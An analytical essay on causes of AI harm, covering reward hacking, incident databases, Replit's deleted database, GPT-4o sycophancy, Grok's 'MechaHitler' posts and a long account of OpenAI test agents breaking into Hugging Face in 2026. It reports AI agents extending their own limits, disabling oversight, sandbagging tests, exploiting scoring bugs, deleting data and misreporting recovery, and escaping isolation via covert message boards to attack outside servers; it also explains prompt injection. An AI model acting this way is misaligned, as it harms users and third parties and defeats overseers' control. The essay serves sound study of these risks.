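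The argument's last step is that a capable agent may treat a limit as an obstacle to its task. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Users could limit how long an experiment ran, which made the limit part of the deployment context. When experiments exceeded the limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend it, when it should have tried to make the experiments faster. This step rests entirely on empirical evidence, because an agent that reaches a limit could just as well stop and report it. Some of that evidence comes from artificial situations. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", wording that comes close to encouraging such behavior.

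None of these steps requires the agent to have motives. An agent may remove a time limit because doing so leads to a finished experiment, just as a chess program may give up its queen because the sacrifice leads to checkmate.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

The standard explanation of such behaviour is that people have to give a system its goal through some instruction or measure that captures only part of what they want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of its examples is a student who copies another student's homework. Reward hacking is specification gaming where the specification is a score, though many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

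The best-known example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not directly by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

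The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its movements to hit each target as it came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. This could happen because the score was a poor measure of racing. Suppose that the targets along the course were worth 1,000 points altogether and one circuit of the lagoon was worth 60. After 17 circuits the circling boat would have 1,020 points, and each further circuit would increase its lead.

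Training can make a rare shortcut common. When an agent finds a shortcut that earns a high reward, training makes the agent more likely to take it again, which earns more reward and reinforces the shortcut further. If each round of training doubled the odds of a shortcut, one that began in 1 attempt in 1,000 would appear in about half of all attempts after ten rounds.

A quirk can also spread from one model to the next. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, describes a case at OpenAI. A reward model, a program that scores another model's answers, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained new models on those answers, and several models ended up with the same habit.

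Clark and Amodei suggested that agents could learn from human demonstrations or from human feedback on the agents' actions. Developers now use human feedback widely, but it is also a kind of score. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a reward that measures the right thing. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent's reward during training could not have revealed the problem, because going to the coin and going to the place earned the same reward.

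Unlike the boat-racing agent, a language model is not collecting points while it works for a customer. The worry is that training on many scored tasks leaves it with a general tendency to satisfy whatever checks its work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives some evidence of this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models from several developers exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked them about such strategies, the models disavowed them, and their answers showed awareness that users did not want this.

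*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) compares AI agents to the genies of folklore, who grant wishes exactly as worded. In its example, an insurance company tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims, and the agent denies them all. Raghavan and Schneier argue that nobody can spell out every restriction on a wish in advance, and that AI has not yet mastered the unstated context that makes a request sensible. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what a person meant and what an agent does. But the models that METR tested could describe what the user wanted and still did something else, so a better grasp of language might not close that gap.

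Clearer instructions may not solve the problem either. In a test cited by MIRI, reward hacking occurred 80 per cent of the time with the original prompt and 95 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for only those methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request plainly did not stop the reward hacking. Instructions are one of the few ways a deployer can change how a model behaves, so their failure here strengthens the case for work by the developer.

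The experts who chose the faulty score in CoastRunners thought it was a reasonable measure, and they learned otherwise only by running the agent. A defender of the deployment view can still fairly say that people chose the score, and that nothing was at stake in a video game.

### How the model and its setting combine

Bengio and colleagues write that developers often cannot meaningfully explain a model's behaviour, anticipate specific failures or show that such failures will not occur. Agents make this more serious because people have fewer chances to intervene. The group found that AI systems had generally become more reliable over the previous year, but that no combination of methods could ensure the high reliability that critical uses require.

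People from more than one camp contributed to these findings. Kapoor was among the writers, and the senior advisers included Narayanan and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the loss of human control, although the text does not necessarily represent any individual's views. According to the text, a loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully and a deployment environment that gave the system an opportunity. The most important features of that environment are how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do.

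A calculation with invented numbers shows how the model and the environment combine:

expected harmful events = runs × failure rate × share of failures that can reach something valuable × share not caught

Suppose that agents carry out 1,000,000 runs and fail in a potentially harmful way in 1 run out of 10,000, which makes 100 failures. If access limits keep nine tenths of these away from anything valuable, 10 remain. If monitoring catches 80 per cent of those in time, the expected number of harmful events is

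1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2

The deployer controls the last two factors, through permissions and monitoring. The developer mainly controls the failure rate, by training and testing the model, although the deployer's instructions can affect it too. Halving any of these factors halves the result, so the choice between the developer's work and the deployer's depends on who can achieve a given reduction with fewer resources. Narayanan and Kapoor think that control is currently the better investment. A deployer could reduce the result to zero by cutting off all access, but the agent would then do little useful work.

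Much depends on where the deployer got the figure of 0.1. Perhaps she noticed that only a tenth of the folders on her system contain anything valuable. That is a sensible estimate for slips that land on a folder at random. It is a bad one if the typical failure consists of finding a way round the access limits. The calculation had in effect treated the failures and the limits as independent. If every failure gets past the limits, the result is

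1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 1 × 0.2 = 20

There are now ten times as many harmful events, although the model fails no more often and the deployer has the same permissions and monitoring. If the same failures also escaped the monitoring, there would be 100 harmful events. The deployer therefore needs to know what kind of failure to expect as well as how often, and she cannot learn that from her list of permissions. Someone has to study how the model behaves when a limit interferes with its task.

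Improving one factor can also worsen another. Passi and Singh argue that people become complacent about agents that work correctly most of the time. A developer who lowers the failure rate may therefore raise the share of failures that nobody catches.

Failures in different runs may also be connected. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a fault in one model can affect all the applications that depend on it, and even separately developed models may share weaknesses. An expected value of 2 accidents could mean a couple of unrelated accidents or a 1 in 50 chance of 100 at once. Organisations that could handle two separate accidents might be unable to cope with a hundred on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the danger of single points of failure as an argument against concentrating AI in a few hands. This danger is also a reason to examine a widely used model more thoroughly than any one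 deployer would have reason to.

### What the threat view adds

In the examples so far, the unwanted behaviour serves the task at hand. The AI Scientist tried to get more time for an experiment, and nothing suggests that it would have kept seeking time after the experiment ended. The threat view concerns systems whose aims would outlast any one task.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and a system cannot pursue a goal once it is switched off. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist interference, whatever its final goal and without any hostility towards people. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), imagines a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. He proposes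 building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to defer to people. Like the predictability view, these arguments start with goals that people have specified badly, but they also require a system that can make long-range plans and is consistent enough to follow them.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks current incidents point in this direction. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he discusses an incident in which the resource was internet access and suggests that energy, computing power or the help of trusting humans might come next. "We're not there yet," he said, but he expects AI eventually to replace humans as the smartest species on the planet. He regards alignment as an engineering problem that people can solve given time, and wants a global agreement to slow AI development.

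Evaluators have also begun to describe AI agents in terms of motive. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs on its own without people's knowledge. This claim is still much weaker than Soares's.

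If the threat view is right, the numbers in the calculation are harder to trust. A system that could recognise a test and behave well in it would fail less often in tests than in use, and its failures would tend to fall where access limits and monitoring were weakest. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The threat view therefore gives a reason to doubt the predictability view's usual assumption that enough careful measurement will show how a tool behaves.

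Critics reply that it is inaccurate to treat these systems as adversaries. According to The Indian Express, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the agents in the recent incidents were still trying to complete their assigned tasks, that humans could intervene, and that there is little evidence so far of persistent goals. In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, some agents tried to interfere with their own scoring, which looks more like reward hacking than rebellion. Measurements of consistency also suggest that agents' errors are often incoherent. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that words such as "scheming" can imply intentions that the behaviour does not establish.

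Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, told The Indian Express that companies describe AI systems in whichever way suits them. They present a system as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but as just a tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane.

The critics are persuasive about the agents that exist now. Their reply is weaker against Bostrom and Russell, who argue about what would happen if systems became much more capable and coherent. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems posed no immediate risk of a loss of control and that experts disagreed widely about the future.

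### Planning for the worst case without assuming intent

People who secure computer systems commonly assume that an agent may behave like an adversary and ask what would stop it from doing harm. They can do this without believing the agent intends anything.

One reason unpredictable tools need technical work is that they run so many times. Suppose an agent accidentally hits a gap in its sandbox in 1 out of 100,000 runs. Over 1,000,000 independent runs, the chance that none of them hits it is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000. A million aimless attempts can find a weakness about as surely as one determined attacker. Agents' attempts are also less random than this, because agents try other routes when the obvious one fails.

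An agent may also end up working for a real adversary. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them may carry them out. This is dangerous even if the agent has no aims of its own, because it can act on the attacker's. A deployer who gives an agent access to both the open web and a bank account has to plan for hostile behaviour, whatever she thinks about the nature of AI.

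Worst-case protection also covers ordinary mistakes, since a spending limit that would stop a thief will also stop a confused program. But this protection costs money and makes agents less useful, and how much of it is worth buying depends partly on whether the deployer thinks failures are accidental or strategic. A deployer who thinks they are accidents can relax the limits as the agent builds up a good record. One who suspects strategic behaviour will give that record less weight, because a system waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would have built up the same record, and will also hesitate to let one copy of a model monitor another.

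The right policy also depends on the cause of the problem. The Indian Express describes stronger security as the response to weak containment, and better alignment as the response to badly specified objectives. The case for slowing development of the most advanced models would become much stronger only if those models began to defeat serious attempts to control them.

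## What records of past harms show about causes

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. It relies mostly on press reports and held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Researchers have sorted these by cause in several ways, and the results differ enough that each side of the dispute can cite figures that support its position.

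### Six mechanisms of harm

For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 incidents that her colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had already studied in depth. They had traced each incident's "chain of harm", the series of events between the use of a system and the injury or loss, and counted an incident only if the system's behaviour led directly to the harm. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns in these chains. Because the incidents were not chosen at random and the database had since grown by more than half, she then sorted a random set of 200 to check that the six patterns still fitted.

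| Mechanism | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system against its developer's intentions | 4chan users made hateful recordings in celebrities' voices |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker makes a system misbehave or stop working | Users tricked ChatGPT into ignoring its safeguards |
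| AI failures | A system makes errors, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased results | Faulty face recognition led police to arrest innocent people |
| Failures of human oversight | People who should catch a system's errors fail to do so | Drivers stopped watching the road in partly automated cars |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does harm in the setting where people put it | Starbucks's scheduling program gave staff erratic hours |

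Only the first three mechanisms involve somebody who means to do harm. In the random sample, Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents to AI failures, by far the largest group. In another 48, somebody apparently meant harm, but she could not tell whether that person had misused an ordinary system or used one built to do harm, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved. An incident can have several mechanisms, so the counts do not add up to 200.

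Most of the incidents were unintentional, but that finding depends partly on how Hoffmann classified borderline cases. She assumed that harm was unintentional unless she had evidence otherwise, and she acknowledges that some of these cases involved negligence, or even reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm.

### Common failures and weak links to capability

Hoffmann finds that AI failures are the most common mechanism of harm, which suggests that the technology is the main problem. This seems to conflict with her conclusion that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with models' capabilities, and that the context and governance of their design, testing and deployment matter more.

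The findings are compatible because a system can fail without being powerful. Arkansas, for instance, used an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care from a questionnaire. The algorithm handled diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme. Recipients complained, but neither the state agency nor the software supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm.

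Hoffmann reads the 89 failures as a sign that people keep deploying systems for purposes the systems cannot yet reliably serve. On that reading, they are also failures of deployment, which lends support to the predictability view. She adds that such failures happen because existing methods of testing and risk management are inadequate, because developers and deployers are not using them properly, or both. The first problem would call for research and the second for enforcement, but news reports seldom show which applies.

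Her claim about capability is less secure. She supports it with examples of harm from simple, single-purpose systems, but a list of harms cannot show how often each kind of system ran without causing any. Suppose simple systems caused 80 of 100 recorded incidents but were running in 10,000 places, while powerful ones caused 20 and were running in 100 places. Simple systems would look four times as harmful in the records, but a powerful system would be 25 times as likely to cause an incident in any given place.

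Hoffmann's examples show that weak systems can cause serious harm, which is enough to support her recommendation that policymakers should not concentrate only on the most advanced models. They provide little evidence about whether capability will matter more once systems can act by themselves, because few of the systems she describes had access to files and passwords, and the agent incidents of 2026 came after her sample.

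Integration harm best supports the claim that context matters. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound, in 2016. An evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers answered emergency calls more slowly and were less likely to make an arrest. A more accurate detector might have prevented some of those dispatches, but Chicago would still have had the same number of officers.

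### Choosing one main cause

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, sorts causes more simply, according to whether the main cause was an AI system or a human. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database displayed these labels for 988 of its incidents. The main cause was AI in 699 of them (71 per cent), human in 281 and something else in 8. The "AI" label covers harm that came from a decision or action of the system, such as generating harmful content. The "human" label covers choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously or using it improperly.

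The figure of 71 per cent is weaker evidence against the deployment view than it looks, because an incident labelled "caused by AI" may still have resulted from a human decision. Of the same 988 incidents, 416 were labelled intentional. Only 289 had a human or other cause, so at least 127 were labelled both intentional and "caused by AI". In many of these, presumably, a person wanted the harm and used a system to produce it.

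An incident can have both kinds of cause. In Arkansas, the algorithm miscalculated, and the state let it determine people's care without adequate checks. People would have kept their hours of care if the calculation had been right or the checks adequate. A coder who must name one main cause has to leave out the other, but Hoffmann can list several mechanisms for the same incident.

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They see a use for several schemes at once, because a scheme for causes and a scheme for harms answer different questions. But they found that nobody had applied any of the database's schemes to all of its incidents. Coders use one of these schemes, Goals, Methods, and Failures, to identify technical causes such as biased training data, and they mark each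 label as "known" or "potential".

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives some idea of how much people disagree. Its researchers asked people to judge whether incidents matched a given question, such as one about injuries involving autonomous vehicles. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of people averaged 0.56 on the vehicle question and 0.68 on one about chatbots. If people agree only moderately about whether an incident fits a topic, they will probably agree less about what mainly caused it.

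A language model did at least as well in the same test, and its agreement with the human raters averaged 0.69 and 0.81. However, each question had only three or four pairings of the model with a human rater, and the researchers suspected that one rater had seen the model's answers. The result is relevant to the MIT labels because they also come from a language model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not completed a systematic validation.

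The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, described in *How is AI harming us?*, now covers 1,600 incidents. The initiative classifies about half of all incidents as intentional, with malicious actors the largest category of risk and system failures the second largest. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) likewise found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the 869 incidents in the database in January 2025. Hoffmann's largest group was AI failures, which may partly reflect how she defined her categories. She counts a chatbot making up a false story as a failure, while Rao and colleagues can count it as misinformation.

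According to the tracker, the share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. These trends do not show that AI systems have become safer or people more dangerous. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and growth in one kind of incident can reduce the share of other kinds even when their number is rising. If there were 100 system failures among 200 incidents in one year and 150 among 500 a few years later, the share would fall from 50 to 30 per cent even though the number of failures rose by half.

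### What reporters can see

Journalists prefer stories that attract attention, so the database is skewed toward them. Hoffmann thinks it probably underrepresents integration harm compared with misuse, which has dominated recent public debate. It also misses harms that don't happen as a single event, such as the effect on education when students rely too much on AI.

Selection affects which causes become known, as well as which incidents. A reporter can see what a chatbot wrote and perhaps what somebody asked it, but not how the developer trained it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of biased instructions to the people who rate a model's answers during training. The public record would probably not show that bias. Press reports are therefore likely to understate the role of developers' decisions.

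Companies with access to their own systems also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. An agent's harmful action may go unrecorded if it triggers no alarm and nobody notices the result.

The records also show little about laboratories. Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels, 958 happened after deployment, in the narrow sense of use by end users, and only 22 happened before it. This could mean that testing is safe, but developers also have little reason to publicise what goes wrong during it.

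A newer paper, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), collects 695 incidents involving agents from the database and a similar repository. It defines agents broadly enough to include Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The paper identifies 12 kinds of breakdown between agents and people, all of which occurred both when the user took part in each step and when the agent took the lead. Cases in which the agent had more autonomy included harm to people who had never used it and actions that nobody could undo.

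Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can see, stop or undo depends on how people have configured the agent as well as on the model. This is plausible, and in some cases nearly true by definition, since a user whom the agent never consults cannot stop a step in advance. They also say that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different configurations. They cannot test this directly with the incidents they collected, because the models and tasks differed along with the level of autonomy. Fuller accounts of individual products can show more of what happened.

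### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a business application with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs software for its users. He had written important limits in capital letters. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that the agent did well enough for eight days, although Lemkin's trust in it was fading. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives. It also made up 4,000 users, and when Lemkin asked whether he could recover the data, it wrongly told him he could not.

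Wang and colleagues quote the agent's report that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze". A model's description of its behaviour is weak evidence of why it did something, but this one matches the main complaint. The freeze was an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent was still technically able to change the live database, so the data were safe only as long as the agent followed the instruction.

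Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged on X that an agent doing development work had deleted data from a live production database, and said this should never be possible. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically. It also started work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Both measures limit what the agent can do without requiring a better model.

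The case supports the deployment view. Software companies routinely keep development work away from live data because programmers make mistakes, so Replit could have foreseen the danger and had a known way to prevent it. Lemkin had less information. He could not tell from eight days of acceptable work what the agent would do on the ninth, and he had no reason to think that instructions in capital letters would fail.

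However, separate databases would not have prevented the false answer about recovery. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still restore. Permissions control what an agent can change but not whether its reports are true, and a user deciding what to do after an accident depends on those reports.

Huang argues instead that people authorise tasks while software checks individual operations, so a series of permitted operations can lead to an outcome that nobody authorised. An approval record might show 47 approved operations but not the outcome they lead to. This is a real difficulty for agents, but Replit is not the best example of it, because deleting a live database is a single operation that a simple rule could have blocked.

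### A changed model: GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The product and its users were otherwise much the same as the week before. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

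In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why an update had made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company examined it alone.

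The new model's results on standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its required pre-release tests did not include one for it. The company decided to trust the favourable results, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

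Whether a deployment decision also caused the harm depends on how much OpenAI could have foreseen. Its testers had given a warning, and it could have waited. But the warning was vague, and the measurements contradicted it. With a good test for sycophancy, the same managers might well have decided differently. This closely fits the predictability view, since the people in charge of the release lacked the forecast they needed.

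### Changed instructions: Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that it also repeated conspiracy theories.

xAI blamed its own software. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the company said that a change to its code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. They remained active for 16 hours. To find out which of them mattered, xAI ran *ablations*, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what difference each one makes.

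xAI identified three instructions to Grok as the cause. One was to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response. The third was to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said the instruction about tone led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly. The company removed the old instructions, reworked the system and published the new system prompt.

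Outsiders can check only part of xAI's account. Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about political correctness and did not find it. The account could still be true, because xAI may never have published the outdated instructions, but the public has to take the company's word for what instructions Grok received.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also made an earlier change over the 4 July weekend, when it added a published instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek also thinks Grok's training probably played a role. Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes how the system tended to behave rather than a line in its instructions.

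In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said that a newer model, Grok 4, searched the web when asked for its surname, because it had none. The search turned up the "MechaHitler" meme, and the model gave undesirable answers as a result. This fault was separate from the earlier one, but it shows that a bad output can outlast the instructions that produced it and affect a later model that finds it online.

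### What the two cases prove together

OpenAI's model changed while its use stayed the same. At xAI, if the company's account is right, only the instructions to the model changed. Both products quickly became worse. A change in either the model or its context can therefore be enough to make a tolerable product harmful, which counts against any claim that safety depends on only one of them.

The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is fairly good. The behaviour appeared with the update, and the company chose to restore the old model, despite some damage to its reputation, after a new system prompt had already helped. But the comparison is imperfect because the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, which some would count as part of the setting. OpenAI also noted that people had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much more than they had a year earlier,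 so the flattery might have done less harm among users in 2024.

xAI's ablations could in principle give stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because engineers can change one line and keep everything else fixed. But the statement quoted by Engadget contains no figures from them. xAI also had an interest in the result, since a few bad lines are easier to remove than a tendency acquired in training, and less embarrassing for a company that sells the model.

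Even with perfect data, neither case could divide the blame between model and setting. Suppose that a company tested two models under two sets of instructions and counted the extremist replies in every 10,000:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 500 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 |

Someone who had only model A would blame the new instructions for the extremist replies, while someone who had compared the two models under those instructions would blame model A. Both would be right, because the harm occurs only when that model receives those instructions. The Grok case corresponds to the top row of this table. Telling a chatbot to match the tone of a conversation is an ordinary request, and a different model might have followed it without praising Hitler, but xAI's account doesn't show whether one would have.

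## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between 10 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May and had resumed the tests on 7 July after repairing an internal service that the agents had taken over. The case is relevant to the deployment view because it involved several human decisions, and to the predictability view because it left an unusually full record of agents doing things their developer did not expect.

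Most of the public evidence dates from 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files to study, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Outsiders have checked much of what the agents did during the incident, but OpenAI's handling of it was outside the researchers' remit, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

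### Warnings before the intrusion

The trouble started in training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the files, but it left a stray file on an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a file it was missing. Agents that found such notes added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

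By 26 May agents had also reached the internet. Around that date an internal team noticed some of this forbidden access and an agent using the message board, but training continued. One of the models OpenAI was training in this period later led the intrusion. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and work with other agents. The company used it only for internal research and never planned to release it.

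On 27 June a security monitor flagged activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also discovered that agents in the test were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

A week later the agents' heavy use of the service made it crash. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. But responders had linked the same test to a message board eight days earlier.

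### The intrusion and the shutdown

On 8 July agents set up a new message board, and within days they had bypassed their isolation and broken into Hugging Face. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran the research model, while GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

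OpenAI did not notice the attack. Hugging Face caught and contained it, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose it was. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected.

Two days later, another alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents inside its own network. Responders did not connect the agents with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

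OpenAI took longer to shut everything down. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. Gyges's point that people can always unplug today's AI holds here, but OpenAI needed nine days to find every running version in its own computing environment.

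### The case against OpenAI's management

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) treat the intrusion as a failure of management. Their article, published on 3 November, draws on a report they wrote for Princeton about "AI model hazards", by which they mean conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They count 64 days between the first warning on 26 May and the last shutdown on 29 July.

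Nguyen and colleagues are mainly concerned with where an investigation should begin. An agent can take many steps without anyone's approval, but people at OpenAI set its goals and the limits on its behaviour. If investigators start by asking why the model acted as it did, they face a new scientific problem, and the company can then say that nobody could have anticipated the harm. Starting instead with the alert of 27 June lets them ask who saw it and why they let the run continue, as people would after any industrial accident. They say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled.

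OpenAI's admissions support much of this. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It already had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a task, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post from the same day, says they "should" have.

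OpenAI also gave its agents tasks that may have had no solution. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The remaining 700 tasks accounted for 7 per cent. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up on the board as any other. Hard tasks also kept agents working for longer, which gave them more time to find the board, so the figure does not measure the effect of impossibility alone. It does show that the trouble was concentrated in a part of the test that OpenAI could have identified from its own results.

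Nguyen and colleagues' chronology makes the June decision look worse than it was, because its entry for 27 June mentions 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, which METR counted on the second board, in July. The responders in June were looking at an earlier board, and nobody has published its size. They did know that agents had contacted one another and were active on a network outside their task. That was reason enough to stop a test of hacking ability, even if nothing pointed to Hugging Face.

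OpenAI could control the agents in the sense that it could switch them off, and it eventually did. But the barriers that its engineers had tested and trusted failed, and failed again the day after the restart. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner, but does not show that it could have kept them running and contained with the defences it had in July.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, explains how so many warnings could have so little effect. A researcher reading a transcript might see odd behaviour in one task. The security team saw suspicious network activity, and the people who ran the package service saw a fault in it. Each group treated what it saw as a problem in its own area, and nobody with the authority to stop the work connected the observations. Singh argues that hiring more reviewers would not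 help much unless someone combines their findings into a judgement about the whole test.

Singh also worries about the restart. He cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found that engineers had come to accept technical problems by repeatedly judging them manageable. She called this the normalisation of deviance. OpenAI seems to have treated the repair of the package service as a reason to carry on, although the repair did not change the agents' tendency to look for ways out. Singh wants a safety team that can refuse a restart, and a written record of the reasons whenever it allows one.

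Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, finds a similar fault in the design of the test. He says in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start, although a long task can create new risks as an agent gains new abilities. He thinks someone should reconsider which tools the agent may use, and whether the task should go on, after each such change.

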